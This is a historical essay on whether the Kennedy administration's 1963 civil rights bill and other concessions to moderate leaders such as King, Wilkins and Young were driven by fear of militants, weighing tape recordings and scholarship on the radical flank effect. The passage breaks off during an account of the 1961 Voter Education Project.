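# Federal concessions to moderate civil rights leaders under pressure from militant groups in the 1960s

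## The organizations, the presidents and the claim about militants

In 1961 law and custom across the American South still segregated schools, restaurants and bus stations and kept many Black people from voting. Two Democratic presidents, John F. Kennedy and, after his assassination in November 1963, Lyndon B. Johnson, spent much of the decade dealing with the heads of a few civil rights organizations who wanted to end this system. Meanwhile, other Black activists were losing patience, and from 1964 riots broke out in the cities. Many sociologists argue that officials bargained with the moderates partly because the militants alarmed them. This is called a radical flank effect, a term for the help or harm that a movement's militants bring to its moderates.

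Kennedy was not an ally of the civil rights movement when he took office. Historian Kent B. Germany's *Inside the Kennedy White House, 1963*, a guide to the president's tape recordings, describes a policy of small steps: a housing order, a few school lawsuits, some minor bills. Through seniority, Southern segregationists in Kennedy's own party controlled many of the committees a bill had to pass through. He wanted to win in 1964 without losing too many of their voters, and he needed Black and white liberals elsewhere to turn out for him. He also tried not to appear to take orders from protest leaders. Johnson inherited Kennedy's unfinished civil rights bill and had many of the same people to talk to.

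### The organizations

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", ranked seven organizations from moderate to radical. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's 1988 book, lists them in that order: the National Urban League, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council (an interracial research body), the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Morgan fairly criticizes Haines for not making clear how he picked them.

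The Urban League worked on jobs. Whitney Young, its executive director from 1961, pressed large corporations to hire Black workers and, according to MIT Black History's *Whitney Young at the White House, 1964*, built closer relations with the federal government. He advised both presidents. The University of Virginia's *Young, Whitney Jr. (1921–1971)* reports that he also kept the League from going bankrupt. The League's finances are relevant because Haines looked for his main evidence in money.

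Roy Wilkins led the NAACP, the oldest and best known of the groups. It relied on lawsuits, lobbying and a network of local branches. Kennedy met with him and other leaders in June 1963. The Legal Defense Fund argued cases in court and had the most influence in Washington at the Supreme Court.

Martin Luther King Jr. and other Black ministers from southern cities formed the SCLC in 1957. They used nonviolent direct action, such as marches, boycotts and sit-ins, to cause disruption, often expecting to be arrested. King had access to the White House, but on awkward terms. On 22 June 1963, after a meeting with the top civil rights leaders, Kennedy took him for a walk in the Rose Garden and advised him to fire two associates whom officials suspected of Communism, but King refused (Today in Civil Liberties History, *President Kennedy Pressures Dr. Martin Luther King to Fire Alleged Communist Associates*).

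CORE was older than the SCLC and had used sit-ins in Chicago in the 1940s. An interracial group of students founded it in 1942, according to the King Institute's *Congress of Racial Equality (CORE)*. Its national director, James Farmer, conceived the Freedom Rides, in which Black and white passengers rode together through the Deep South to test a Supreme Court ruling against segregation in interstate travel. EBSCO dates the rides from 4 May to August 1961. CORE influenced Washington in that period less by giving advice than by creating situations that Kennedy could not ignore. A mob firebombed one of the buses, and he had to send federal marshals to Alabama.

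SNCC grew out of the student sit-ins of 1960. John Lewis represented it at the White House in August 1963, and Stokely Carmichael was its chairman by June 1966. Haines puts SNCC at the radical end of his line, but its representatives still met with Kennedy. James Forman of SNCC appears beside Wilkins in King, Randolph and colleagues (1963), *Press conference after meeting with John F. (John Fitzgerald) Kennedy*, a film made after the June meeting. Lewis stands with Kennedy, King and Young in a White House photograph of 28 August that The Park Record reprinted. In the summer of 1963, then, Kennedy's officials talked to SNCC as well as to the moderate half of Haines's list.

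*Waves of Contention* (2015) instead divides the movement's organizations into conservative, moderate and radical ones. The conservatives link the movement to state officials, and the moderates link the conservatives to the radicals. The Urban League would fit the conservative role well and the SCLC the moderate one. This division may describe the movement in 1963 better than a single line from left to right.

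### Four kinds of militancy

Accounts of the decade often use "militant" for four things that had little in common. Chenoweth and Schock's *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* offers a way to distinguish them. It observes that scholars call a group radical because of its methods, the extent of the change it seeks, or its rhetoric and unwillingness to compromise, and that a group can be radical in one respect and moderate in another.

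Nonviolent direct action was radical only in its method. The Freedom Riders asked for something the Supreme Court had already ordered. In Birmingham, Alabama, in the spring of 1963, the SCLC and its local allies marched, filled the jails and finally brought children into the demonstrations. Their settlement with white business leaders provided for desegregating downtown businesses and more jobs for Black workers. The method was familiar by then; Farmer credited King with making nonviolence "a household word", according to the King Institute's *Farmer, James*.

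Black nationalism was radical in its aims and language. Its largest organization was the Nation of Islam, whose members the press and officials called Black Muslims. Its most famous speaker was Malcolm X, who attacked King's peaceful methods. By one estimate, the Nation grew from about 500 members in the early 1950s to 25,000 a decade later; by another, it grew from 1,200 to 50,000 or even 75,000. Malcolm X left the Nation in March 1964, saying among other things that he wanted to work with civil rights leaders. Gunmen killed him in February 1965.

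Several hours of rioting followed the bombing of King's motel in Birmingham in May 1963, and far larger riots came in 1964, 1965 and 1968. A president could fear riots, but they had no organization or leader he could meet with, so anyone who could plausibly claim to calm the streets had some value to him.

Black Power became a national slogan in June 1966, when Carmichael led a chant of it on the March Against Fear through Mississippi. The disagreement behind it was partly about white participation and armed protection. *The Ballot and the Bullet* (Umoja, 2021) describes a late-night meeting in a Memphis church at which Carmichael proposed to play down white participation and to bring in the Deacons for Defense and Justice, an armed Black group from Louisiana, as guards. Floyd McKissick of CORE supported him, while King insisted on nonviolence. That October, Huey Newton and Bobby Seale founded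 the Black Panther Party, whose members carried weapons openly.

The same people and organizations moved between the labels "militant" and "moderate" within a few years. In the 1950s Alabama and other southern states tried to get rid of the NAACP as a dangerous organization, and Haines stresses, in Morgan's summary, that whites once considered it radical. Many officials saw King as a militant in early 1963. Attorney General Robert Kennedy wanted the demonstrators "into the courts and out of the streets", and King was the most visible leader of the street protests. That September, four days after a bomb killed four girls in a Birmingham church, King and other Black leaders met with the president. In the transcript that KC Johnson published, one of them insists that they are still preaching nonviolence while their people ask, "What's the use?" This was a moderate position compared with Malcolm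 X's. McKissick moved in the opposite direction. King, McKissick and colleagues (1963), a broadcast interview from the day of the March on Washington, presents him as one of the march's respectable leaders, along with Wilkins and Young. Three years later he headed CORE as it adopted Black Power and limited the role of whites.

Any claim about "militants" therefore means little without a named group and a date. The table lists selected federal actions beside the protests and violence of the same months.

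| Date | Federal action | Protest, violence or riot |
|---|---|---|
| May–August 1961 | Kennedy sends marshals to Montgomery, Alabama | Freedom Rides; white mobs attack the riders |
| September–October 1962 | Kennedy sends the Army to the University of Mississippi to secure the enrolment of James Meredith, a Black veteran | A white riot on campus kills two people |
| 28 February 1963 | Kennedy announces a package of weak civil rights measures | |
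| April–May 1963 | The Justice Department brokers the Birmingham settlement of 10 May | Birmingham campaign; bombings on 11 May, then disorder |
| 11–12 June 1963 | Kennedy announces a broad civil rights bill | A white supremacist murders Medgar Evers of the NAACP |
| 28 August 1963 | Kennedy receives the leaders of the march | March on Washington |
| 15 September 1963 | Kennedy mobilizes troops but keeps them out of Birmingham | Bombing of the 16th Street Baptist Church |
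| 1964 | Civil Rights Act | Freedom Summer in Mississippi; murder of three CORE workers; urban riots |
| 1965 | Voting Rights Act | Assassination of Malcolm X; Watts riot in Los Angeles |
| June 1966 | | March Against Fear; "Black Power" |
| 1968 | Civil Rights Act, with fair housing provisions | Assassination of King; riots across the country |

### What the radical flank effect is

The phrase "radical flank" comes from the women's movement. The political scientist Jo Freeman used it in 1975 for the more revolutionary women's groups, which could make other feminist organizations look respectable by comparison. In Chenoweth and Schock's account of her work, lesbian and socialist feminist groups raised the bargaining power of mainstream bodies such as the National Organization for Women. Similar remarks about Black Power were already in print by 1975. Haines made the idea measurable, first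 in a 1984 article on the funding of civil rights groups and then in a book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*. He argued in the book that growing Black radicalism made the mainstream organizations more successful. He was disputing a common belief that the radicals had done the movement more harm than good by provoking white backlash.

His definition involves radicals, moderates and an outside audience. In *Radical Flank Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, Haines adds that the audience decides which groups count as radical or moderate, based on how legitimate it finds their aims, language and tactics. Militants can help moderates by making them look less threatening, or by creating a crisis that officials settle by dealing with them. They can also harm the movement by bringing repression on everyone, scaring off participants and sympathizers, or discrediting the cause.

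This claim is narrower than "protest works", though people who cite the 1960s often treat the two as the same. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) reports a finding by three social scientists that counties with an active civil rights movement received almost 50 percent more money from the War on Poverty, Johnson's anti-poverty programme, than counties without one. If the protests caused the extra spending, the finding is a good example of protest working, but a movement with no split between militants and moderates could have produced the same result.

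Whether the Birmingham campaign produced a flank effect depends on which organizations are classed as militant. If the SCLC was the militant party and the NAACP and Urban League were the moderates, the bill of June 1963 could be a flank effect, because it met demands that those two organizations had made for years. If the SCLC was the moderate party, its own marches may have moved Kennedy, which would be a direct effect of protest. Establishing a flank effect in that case would require evidence that Kennedy was also influenced by fear of a more alarming group, such as the Black Muslims or rioters.

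### Four links to test

The positive version of the claim is a chain, and each link can break separately.

*Officials saw a militant threat.* The best evidence would be tapes and memoranda from before a decision that name a group and record what officials thought it might do. Speeches are weaker evidence, since politicians and movement leaders both had reasons to invoke extremists in public. The link fails if officials feared something else, and Kennedy had many other worries. Much of the crisis management on Germany's list of recordings concerns violence by white southerners, and much of the rest concerns votes in Congress.

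The claim that officials therefore favoured moderates depends on the militant threat being the cause. Young's access to presidents is no evidence of this if they would have consulted him anyway. Better evidence would be a change in invitations, protection or help after the threat grew, with officials giving the threat as their reason. A turn against the whole movement would be evidence against the claim. The meeting of 22 June 1963 offers some evidence for each side. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *President Kennedy Tries, Fails to Get Civil Rights Leaders to Cancel March*, Kennedy asked the leaders to call off the March on Washington, and the veteran labour leader A. Philip Randolph answered that Black Americans were "already in the street" and that probably nobody could get them off. Randolph was offering himself as the reasonable alternative to a force he did not control,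 but this does not establish whether Kennedy accepted the offer for that reason.

The claim requires that officials granted something they would otherwise have withheld. The year 1963 provides an unusually good baseline, because the weak February package can be compared with the much broader bill of June. The cause of the difference is harder to establish. Morgan reports Haines's point that the major laws of 1964 and 1965 all passed during a racial crisis and addressed old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League. That timing is consistent with a flank effect, but equally consistent with direct action forcing the laws through by itself or a majority finally forming in Congress. A case in which officials refused a particular measure and later accepted it while citing the militants would greatly strengthen the claim, unless the measure was already on its way before the threat appeared, which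 would weaken it.

*Moderates gained from it.* Haines relied mainly on what he called exogenous income, money from outside supporters, though he had to estimate or leave blank nearly half of the figures. Chenoweth and Schock object that an organization can raise more money while its cause loses ground. They cite Omar Wasow's 2015 study of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s, which found that voters near violent protests moved toward Republican candidates and voters near frequent nonviolent protests moved toward Democrats. They also cite William Gamson, who examined 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945 and found that less militant groups did no better when more militant ones were active alongside them. Chenoweth and Schock's own data, on 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns around the world, also show no benefit from armed groups, but those campaigns sought to bring down governments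 or win independence, aims very different from getting a law through Congress. For the 1960s, the claim that moderates gained would fail if their money and access did not grow as the militants did, or if they lost more to backlash than they had won. The second possibility cannot be judged from 1964 and 1965 alone, because much of any loss would have come later.

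## What Kennedy's officials feared in 1963

In 1963, Kennedy's civil rights policy changed in less than four months. He taped many of his meetings, and the tapes from that year are the best place to check whether officials saw a militant threat and which militants they had in mind.

On 28 February 1963, Kennedy asked Congress to help more Black southerners register to vote, speed up school desegregation, limit discrimination in federally controlled areas and extend the Civil Rights Commission. His language was stronger than his proposals. Andrews and Gaby (2015), in *Local Protest and Federal Policy*, point out that he now called equality a matter of right and told Congress that a Black baby could expect to live seven years less than a white baby. But nothing in the package would have required an ordinary restaurant in Alabama to serve a Black customer. Wilkins thought 1962 had been perhaps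 the movement's lowest moment of the Kennedy years, and few people inside or outside the administration expected a major civil rights law.

### Birmingham

The SCLC's main ally in Birmingham was the Alabama Christian Movement for Human Rights, led by Fred Shuttlesworth, a minister who had survived the dynamiting of his house in 1956. Police arrested King on Good Friday, 12 April. In his cell he wrote the "Letter from Birmingham Jail", which defended breaking unjust laws and was addressed to white clergymen who had criticized the demonstrations.

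In his "Letter from Birmingham Jail," King placed himself between Black people who had resigned themselves to segregation and the embittered Black nationalists. He warned that if whites dismissed the nonviolent leaders as agitators, millions of Black people would turn to nationalism. King evidently thought this warning would move white readers, and he had every reason to make the nationalist threat sound large. His letter is not evidence of what anyone in the White House feared.

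The campaign reached its height from 3 to 7 May, when children joined the marches. Eugene "Bull" Connor, the commissioner in charge of the police, had just lost an election for mayor but refused to leave office. He used dogs and high-pressure hoses against the marchers and arrested thousands of people.

On 4 May Kennedy received twenty members of Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobbying group. When one of them brought up a photograph in that day's *New York Times* of a police dog attacking a Black teenager in Birmingham, Kennedy snapped, "There's no federal law we could pass to do anything about that picture," according to The New York Sun's *New Tape Shows a Different Side of JFK*. He expected matters in the South to get "much worse". In a longer extract from the tape, in the Miller Center's *Meetings*, he calls Birmingham "intolerable" and complains about a reporter who condemned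 the city while eating every day at a Washington club that turned away Black ambassadors. In these extracts he is angry at Connor and at liberals who thought he had done too little, and he does not mention nationalists or rioters.

Horace Huntley of the Birmingham Civil Rights Institute rejected the president's excuse when the tape came out. Laws were being broken in Birmingham, he told the newspaper, and Kennedy had found the authority to send marshals to Alabama in 1961 and Mississippi in 1962. Kennedy also made the legal point in public, saying at a news conference on 8 May that the administration did not believe anyone had violated federal civil rights statutes, according to a description of the film on Umbra Search, an online catalogue of Black history archives. He preferred mediation, and Burke Marshall, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, was already in Birmingham trying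 to end what Kennedy called a "spectacle" that was damaging reputations.

The white business leaders agreed to negotiate on 7 May and settled on 10 May, before the bombings of 11 May and the disorder that followed. The disorder therefore cannot explain the settlement, whatever its effect on opinion in Washington, but the marches and Connor's response to them can.

### The night of the bombings

Shortly before midnight on 11 May, bombs exploded at the home of King's brother and at the motel where King usually stayed. On the afternoon of 12 May, Kennedy returned from Camp David and met with his brother Robert, Marshall, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Army chief of staff. The tape of this meeting contains the two remarks that best support the case for a flank effect.

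While looking at photographs of the damage, Kennedy wondered whether Black Muslims could have set off the explosions. His brother thought it unlikely. The question shows that the Nation of Islam was on the president's mind, but it also suggests that he knew little about the Nation or about the record of white bombers in Birmingham. The flank argument depends on his believing that Black Americans would join the Nation if he failed to act, and here he was only asking who had committed a crime.

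Marshall came much closer to describing a flank effect. Germany reports him saying that if the agreement of 10 May fell apart, "the Negroes will become uncontrollable". He was giving the risk of disorder as a reason to protect a bargain with moderate leaders, and he said this in private, before the decision. But he had negotiated the agreement and naturally wanted to save it. He also feared a crowd with no organization or programme, so his remark supports a flank effect only if rioters count as a flank.

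The officials considered sending the Army into Birmingham but instead moved troops to nearby bases and kept them there. Kennedy went on television at nine that evening. In his *Radio and Television Remarks Following Renewal of Racial Strife in Birmingham* (Kennedy, 1963), he said that the bombings had led to rioting and promised that the government would do whatever was necessary to preserve order.

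### Drafting the bill

By 20 May Kennedy and his advisers were discussing a different kind of law. They all agreed it must ban discrimination in public accommodations, meaning restaurants, hotels, theatres and similar businesses open to the public. They had little enthusiasm for a federal commission on fair employment, because they expected Republicans and conservative southern Democrats to oppose it. Robert Kennedy argued against a proposal known as Title III, which would have given the Justice Department wide authority to act against violations of people's rights. He thought it would stop the bill from passing, or, if it passed, give his department more work than it could handle.

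Of the proposals, Title III came closest to addressing the police conduct shown in the photograph of the police dog. The officials resisted it but backed the ban on segregated restaurants, choosing to remove a reason for demonstrating rather than protect the demonstrators. That choice is consistent with a government that worried mainly about the demonstrations themselves.

The same meeting makes it hard to believe that officials saw King as a comfortable alternative to someone worse. One speaker complained that the trouble with King was that "everybody thinks he's our boy". Robert Kennedy repeated gossip from the comedian Dick Gregory that Wilkins hated King. The president's advisers knew that association with King would lose them white votes, and they had reason to doubt that they could bargain with the moderates as a single group.

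At a Cabinet meeting the next day, Robert Kennedy told the story of Birmingham, and someone recalled a night when "you were going to have a real war" there. The discussion then turned to an embarrassing question from the city's white businessmen, who had asked why they should hire Black workers when the federal government hardly hired any in Alabama. The head of the Civil Service Commission reported on the numbers, and the administration hastily began looking for ways to improve them.

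Robert Kennedy made his fullest inquiry into nationalism on 24 May, in a meeting that was not taped. At his father's Manhattan apartment, he met a group he had asked the novelist James Baldwin to bring. He wanted to discuss why anger was building in the northern ghettos and why the established leaders could not or would not calm it. Larry Tye writes in HistoryNet that Kennedy deliberately left out King and the heads of the NAACP and Urban League because he wanted to hear criticism of them. Kennedy listed the administration's achievements, explained that the Democratic Party was in revolt, and asked why so many Black people were turning to Malcolm X and the Black Muslims.

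Jerome Smith, a 24-year-old CORE organizer and former Freedom Rider, was in New York for treatment of injuries from a beating. He told Attorney General Robert Kennedy that Kennedy had the wrong threat in mind, and that the danger to white America would come when people like Smith, who believed in nonviolence, lost hope. Smith said that if the police came at him again with guns, dogs and hoses, he would use a weapon of his own. He also said he would not fight for the United States abroad, which shocked Kennedy, who had lost a brother in the Second World War. The playwright Lorraine Hansberry told Kennedy that Smith was the only man in the room he should listen to.

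On 25 May Robert Kennedy telephoned his brother, who was in a meeting with McNamara. The recorder picked up only the president's side of the call and his summary for McNamara. The president said that Robert's meeting had been a "disaster" and that half the guests had walked out. He understood their complaint to be that the administration had done nothing.

Robert Kennedy's first reaction is relevant to how officials chose their partners. He told the historian Arthur Schlesinger that he couldn't talk to Baldwin's guests the way he could talk to King or Wilkins. He had arranged the evening because King and Wilkins frustrated him, but it made them look more reasonable. This is close to what the theory predicts, although Kennedy was comparing their manners and knowledge of the law more than their programmes. Within days he had softened, and he told friends that in Smith's place he might feel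 differently about the country too. Tye treats the evening as a step in Kennedy's moral education. If it was also that, sympathy and alarm were pushing him in the same direction.

The meeting cannot have produced the bill's main provision, the ban on discrimination in public accommodations, because Kennedy's advisers had agreed on it four days earlier. The attorney general was also already interested in Malcolm X, which was one of his reasons for calling the meeting.

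On 1 June the advisers met again, this time with Vice President Johnson, and worked on the wording of that provision and when to send the bill to Congress. Robert Kennedy repeated that he wanted to move the demonstrators from the streets to the courts. The administration had been trying to steer protest toward lawsuits and voter registration since 1961, but officials now accepted that existing law gave the courts too little basis to act.

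Two days later Kennedy spoke by phone with Jimmie Davis, the governor of Louisiana, who wanted him to use federal power to stop the demonstrations. Kennedy said the demonstrations were "moving up north". The remark, like the meeting with Baldwin, shows that the administration no longer saw protest as a southern problem it could leave to southern cities.

Marshall (1968), *Oral History Transcript*, an interview for the Johnson Library, describes the country in May 1963 as in "absolute turmoil because of Birmingham". Marshall recalled that the trouble was repeating itself everywhere and that both Black and white people were "on President Kennedy's neck". At the president's request, he had gone to see Johnson about the bill. Johnson doubted that it could pass, and he stressed that the basic problem was economic and that the government should create jobs. Marshall thought this was valid but beside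 the point for the moment. He said that an anti-poverty bill, however good, "would not have met the needs of the situation", which required a solution to the problem of restaurants, "a silly problem really". Marshall warned his interviewer that his memory was bad and that he mixed up conversations from different years, so the details are less reliable than the general picture. But his account of why restaurants came first agrees with the tape of 20 May.

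Kennedy announced the bill on television on 11 June, a few hours after federal officials had faced down Governor George Wallace over the admission of Black students to the University of Alabama. It would ban segregation in public accommodations, let the attorney general bring school desegregation suits and create a Community Relations Service to mediate racial disputes. It was vague on jobs. Kennedy said that events "in Birmingham and elsewhere" had so increased the cries for equality that no legislature could "prudently choose to ignore them". The word "prudently" suggests he was weighing a danger, but he named no group as its source.

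### A warning that did not work

King warned Kennedy of violence in person on 19 September, after the bombing of the 16th Street Baptist Church, at a meeting with Shuttlesworth and other Black leaders from Birmingham. In the transcript in the Miller Center's *JFK Meeting Tapes 111.7 and 112.1*, he says that Black residents are near a "breaking point" and that, without some dramatic step to protect them, Birmingham might see "the worst race rioting we've ever seen in this country". KC Johnson's *Civil Rights Tapes* records that King also told the president his people were asking "What's the use?" of nonviolence.

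The delegation wanted federal troops, but Kennedy urged them to stay calm. If Black people started shooting at whites, he said, "we lose". He told them that Wallace was in a bad position because the Black community had behaved so well, and that it would lose the support it had built up when the first innocent white person died. Without that support, he said, neither he nor Congress could do much. He called the violence the community was suffering "a very hard price" that it had to pay.

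This exchange is a problem for any simple version of the flank effect. A moderate leader told the president privately and plainly that riots would follow if he did nothing, and the president refused the main request. Kennedy evidently believed that Black violence would harm the moderates, and he used that belief to urge them to be patient. Although he had already made his large concession in June, and troops were a separate matter that he had also avoided in May, the warning alone did not move him.

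On 23 September, Kennedy met with white leaders from Birmingham, and Kent Germany notes that he pressed them much harder than he had the Black delegation. In the Miller Center's *JFK Meeting Tapes 112.6 and 113.1*, Kennedy says he is worried about what will happen if Black Americans as a whole lose confidence in the national government. He says he does not mean "these fellows", who he thinks cannot "deliver". He seems to have been referring to the Black leaders he had just met. If so, he was negotiating with moderates who he doubted could control their own side.

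He also told the white visitors that the ban on segregation in public accommodations was "nothing". Few Black people would have the money to stay in a Birmingham hotel, he said, and integrating the Army had been far harder. Kennedy was trying to persuade segregationists to accept the bill, so he would have played it down in any case. But Marshall's phrase "silly problem" also suggests that both men thought the concession at the centre of the bill would demand little of white southerners in practice.

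### Protest in too many places

Andrews and Gaby offer the most developed account of what the administration feared, and nationalists play no part in it. They asked how protests aimed at local lunch counters and theatres came to influence a president. They measured the amount of protest using *New York Times* reports from fourteen southern and border states, and federal attention using the political scientist Daniel Gillion's counts of official acts concerning race. They read Justice Department memoranda and papers in the Kennedy Library to learn what officials thought.

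| Year | Executive orders on race | Presidential statements on race | Congressional hearings on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1961 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 1962 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 1963 | 6 | 22 | 25 |
| 1964 | 1 | 63 | 11 |

These counts confirm that attention rose sharply in 1963. They cannot date the change within the year, and hearings were already increasing before Birmingham.

In the newspaper data, February and March 1960, when students began the lunch-counter sit-ins, each had more protest than any month of 1963. But in the spring and summer of 1963, protest stayed high for longer and many campaigns ran at the same time. Andrews and Gaby also cite an estimate from earlier books of 758 demonstrations and more than 13,000 arrests in ten weeks of that spring.

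The administration would soon run out of mediators if it sent Marshall or a colleague to each local conflict over segregation. Few people now remember the one in Fayetteville, North Carolina, where no national figure led the protests and there was no official like Bull Connor. Students from a historically Black college had tried and failed to integrate the town's lunch counters in February 1960. On 18 May 1963, 225 students from the college picketed downtown businesses, and four days later a thousand people marched. The mayor said he favoured desegregation but would not force it on anyone. On 14 June white onlookers clashed with demonstrators, the police fired tear gas at both, and 140 people went to jail. In July about 50 servicemen joined one of the marches. The local NAACP and the mayor's committee reached an agreement on 19 July, and by October most of the town's restaurants and hotels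 had desegregated.

Robert Kennedy apparently saw it that way. Andrews and Gaby quote a history of the Civil Rights Act in which he studies a map where pins mark the trouble spots, with more added every day, and concludes that the government can no longer run around the country like firemen putting out brush fires. From 20 May his department kept its own count of demonstrations, which reached 978 by 8 August and 2,062 by the end of the year, in 315 cities and 40 states. Most of these took place after President Kennedy had announced the bill, so they cannot have caused it, though they do indicate that it did not end the protests. The department started counting just as drafting began, which more strongly suggests that the demonstrations worried officials at the time.

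According to Andrews and Gaby, the administration changed its mind because officials came to see protest as broad, lasting, disruptive and legitimate. A memorandum by Louis Oberdorfer, an assistant attorney general, expresses nearly all of these views. He wrote it on 4 June for a meeting with hotel, restaurant and theatre owners, part of an effort to get businesses to desegregate voluntarily. He argued that more protest was "inevitable" and that disturbances were "bad for living and bad for business" and hurt the country's reputation abroad. He also had no doubt that the protesters' demands were correct. The memorandum partly records what he thought would persuade the owners, but the department's private counting and Marshall's later recollection suggest that he believed it too.

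Andrews and Gaby admit that they leave out Congress, the civil rights lobby and public opinion, but argue that none of these changed much in the first half of 1963, while protest did. This is a good argument against crediting the lobbyists or the polls with the June bill. It doesn't rule out the influence of the nationalists, whose membership had been growing for years and whom the attorney general was asking about in May. Andrews and Gaby did not set out to measure officials' fear of the nationalists, so the fact that their explanation omits the nationalists is weak evidence that officials did not fear them.

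In July 1963 Robert Kennedy spoke to a council of leading businessmen, and its chairman, Frederick Kappel of AT&T, wrote to the members about the speech. By Kappel's account, the attorney general believed that exclusion from restaurants, hotels and shops was the main cause of the emotion and the "elements of radicalism" that were winning support for demonstrations and sit-ins. On this view, the civil rights bill would remove the radicals' strongest grievance. But the radicalism Kappel described led to sit-ins, which were the method of CORE, SNCC and the SCLC, and he did not mention the Nation of Islam.

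### Four causes at once

By the time the advisers met on 20 May, the administration faced nonviolent mass protest, white violence, disorder by Black residents and a growing nationalist movement. The recordings can establish that an official had one of these on his mind by a certain date, but they are much weaker evidence of how officials ranked them. Kennedy recorded only some of his conversations, and there is no White House recording for 11 June. Germany's summaries pick a few sentences out of long meetings, and one question about the Black Muslims does not show how much of the talk they took up. Even full transcripts have limits. Suzanne Forbes, an archivist at the Kennedy Library, calls them "imperfect abstracts of spoken conversation" in *The Papers of John Fitzgerald Kennedy* (1994). Advisers also use meetings to argue for what they want, and one who wants a bill will mention whichever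 danger he thinks will persuade the president.

The order of events and the contents of the bill are firmer evidence, and both point most strongly to nonviolent protest as the cause of the bill. The protests came first and produced the settlement of 10 May before the disorder that followed the bombings. The bill's main provision met the demand that demonstrators were making in Birmingham, Fayetteville and hundreds of other places. A British diplomatic summary of 6 August, reproduced in the National Archives' *British summary of the effects of the Birmingham riots on US policy* (1963), likewise states that Black Americans had turned to nonviolent direct action and that Birmingham "forced the President to recast his policy". It mentions pressure on Black leaders from their own "left" mainly as a future danger if southern senators blocked the bill.

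White violence gave the protests much of their force, as Kennedy's anger over the photograph shows. But white mobs had burned a bus in 1961 and killed two people at the University of Mississippi in 1962, and each time Kennedy sent marshals or soldiers but proposed no major law. Medgar Evers was murdered a few hours after the speech of 11 June, too late to influence it. White violence probably mattered most where it met a large, disciplined movement. Kennedy gave King the same explanation for Wallace's weakness in September.

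Fear of disorder by Black residents is harder to dismiss. Disorder broke out between the February package and the June bill, the president discussed it the next day, and Marshall named it as the danger if the agreement failed. But the officials who spoke of turmoil rarely separated riots from marches. Kappel's letter, for example, groups together "the demonstrations, the riots and other serious situations." If the Justice Department saw sit-ins and riots as different degrees of the same trouble, it may be impossible to say which it feared more.

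Of the four proposed causes, nationalism has the least support. The president asked one mistaken question about the Black Muslims, and his brother spent an evening finding out why people followed Malcolm X. This shows concern but does not connect it to the bill, and the bill's contents count against a connection. Robert Kennedy associated the nationalists with the northern ghettos, where people were angrier about slums and jobs than about being barred from hotels. A government trying mainly to compete with Malcolm X would have had good reason to take Johnson's advice and lead with employment, but employment was the weakest part of Kennedy's June bill.

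The fear that officials did express does not fit well with a theory about rival organizations. The residents Marshall called "uncontrollable" lived in the city where King and Shuttlesworth had just led a nonviolent campaign. King's warning in September was about his own followers, and Jerome Smith was talking about himself. All three feared what nonviolent people might do once they gave up on nonviolence, and people could give it up without joining the Nation of Islam.

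## How officials and donors steered protest, 1961 to 1963

Two years before the Birmingham campaign, the Kennedy administration tried to move young activists from street protest to voter registration, and it found foundations willing to pay for the change. The result was the Voter Education Project (VEP), the decade's earliest case of a preference for moderate methods being backed with money. In June 1963 a donor organized a joint fund for the main civil rights organizations, and in the same week Kennedy asked their leaders to give up the March on Washington. Malcolm X later argued that the fund and the march were part of one plan to tame the movement.

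### The bargain over the Freedom Rides

Robert Kennedy first tried to contain the Freedom Rides through a deal with Senator James Eastland, a segregationist. Kennedy accepted that police in Jackson, Mississippi, would arrest the riders as soon as they arrived, and Eastland promised that nobody would attack them, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *President Kennedy Fails to Support Freedom Ride*. The arrests began on 24 May 1961. Robert Kennedy admitted the deal and defended it in a 1964 interview, as Today in Civil Liberties History notes elsewhere. Mississippi had jailed 328 riders by the end of the summer, but the rides achieved their aim when the Interstate Commerce Commission ordered bus and train terminals to integrate. *Speech concerning Civil Rights Movement overview*, an undated text, credits the riders with this result.

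On 16 June Robert Kennedy met some of the activists at the Justice Department. Their leader was Diane Nash, whose group of Nashville students had continued the rides after the first riders gave up. Kennedy urged the activists to register voters instead, and hinted that private foundations would give them grants if they did. A few were tempted, but most agreed with Nash that the rides and sit-ins should go on, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Freedom Ride Leader Diane Nash Rebuffs AG Robert Kennedy*.

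Kennedy had reasonable arguments for voter registration. Dobson (2014), in *Freedom Funders*, reports that Kennedy called the denial of the vote the root of the problem and segregated lunch counters a symptom. He also pointed out that federal law gave him stronger tools to enforce voting rights than to integrate restaurants. Dobson adds that Kennedy had unstated motives as well. Kennedy expected registration to provoke less white violence than demonstrations, which would take pressure off the administration, and he assumed that most new Black voters would vote Democratic.

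But Kennedy did not introduce the activists to the idea. Timothy Jenkins of the National Student Association, who had arranged the meeting, had already proposed his own all-out registration drive. Ella Baker, an organizer on the YWCA staff, wrote to him five days after the meeting. She had heard that the meeting was "not particularly fruitful", but she strongly supported his proposal (Baker 1961). She sent him contacts for a project in Mississippi, including Amzie Moore, whom she expected to be central to it, and Robert Moses, a New York mathematics teacher. Some students had already reacted badly to the plan at a meeting in Louisville, and she hoped SNCC's October conference could be "guided" toward it. Kennedy was therefore putting federal influence and the prospect of money behind one side of an existing argument among activists.

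### The foundations and the tax exemption

Harold Fleming connected the Justice Department with the Taconic Foundation, on whose board he sat. He had directed the Southern Regional Council, an interracial research body in Atlanta, and now ran a Washington think tank and advised Kennedy's officials on civil rights. Stephen Currier paid for the think tank. Currier was about thirty and had married a granddaughter of the banker Andrew Mellon, and he gave away much of her income through Taconic, the couple's foundation. *Philanthropy and Social Movements* (Abrahamson, 2016) gives the fullest account of these dealings. The foundation commissioned the history, but Abrahamson kept control of its conclusions.

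On 28 July 1961 Taconic brought the three sides together in its New York offices. King, Wilkins, Farmer and Whitney Young attended, along with Charles McDew and Marion Barry of SNCC. Burke Marshall came from the Justice Department and Harris Wofford from the White House, and several small foundations sent representatives. After five and a half hours they agreed on a large voter registration campaign, which foundations would fund and the Southern Regional Council would coordinate. According to Dobson, King moved that the council administer it.

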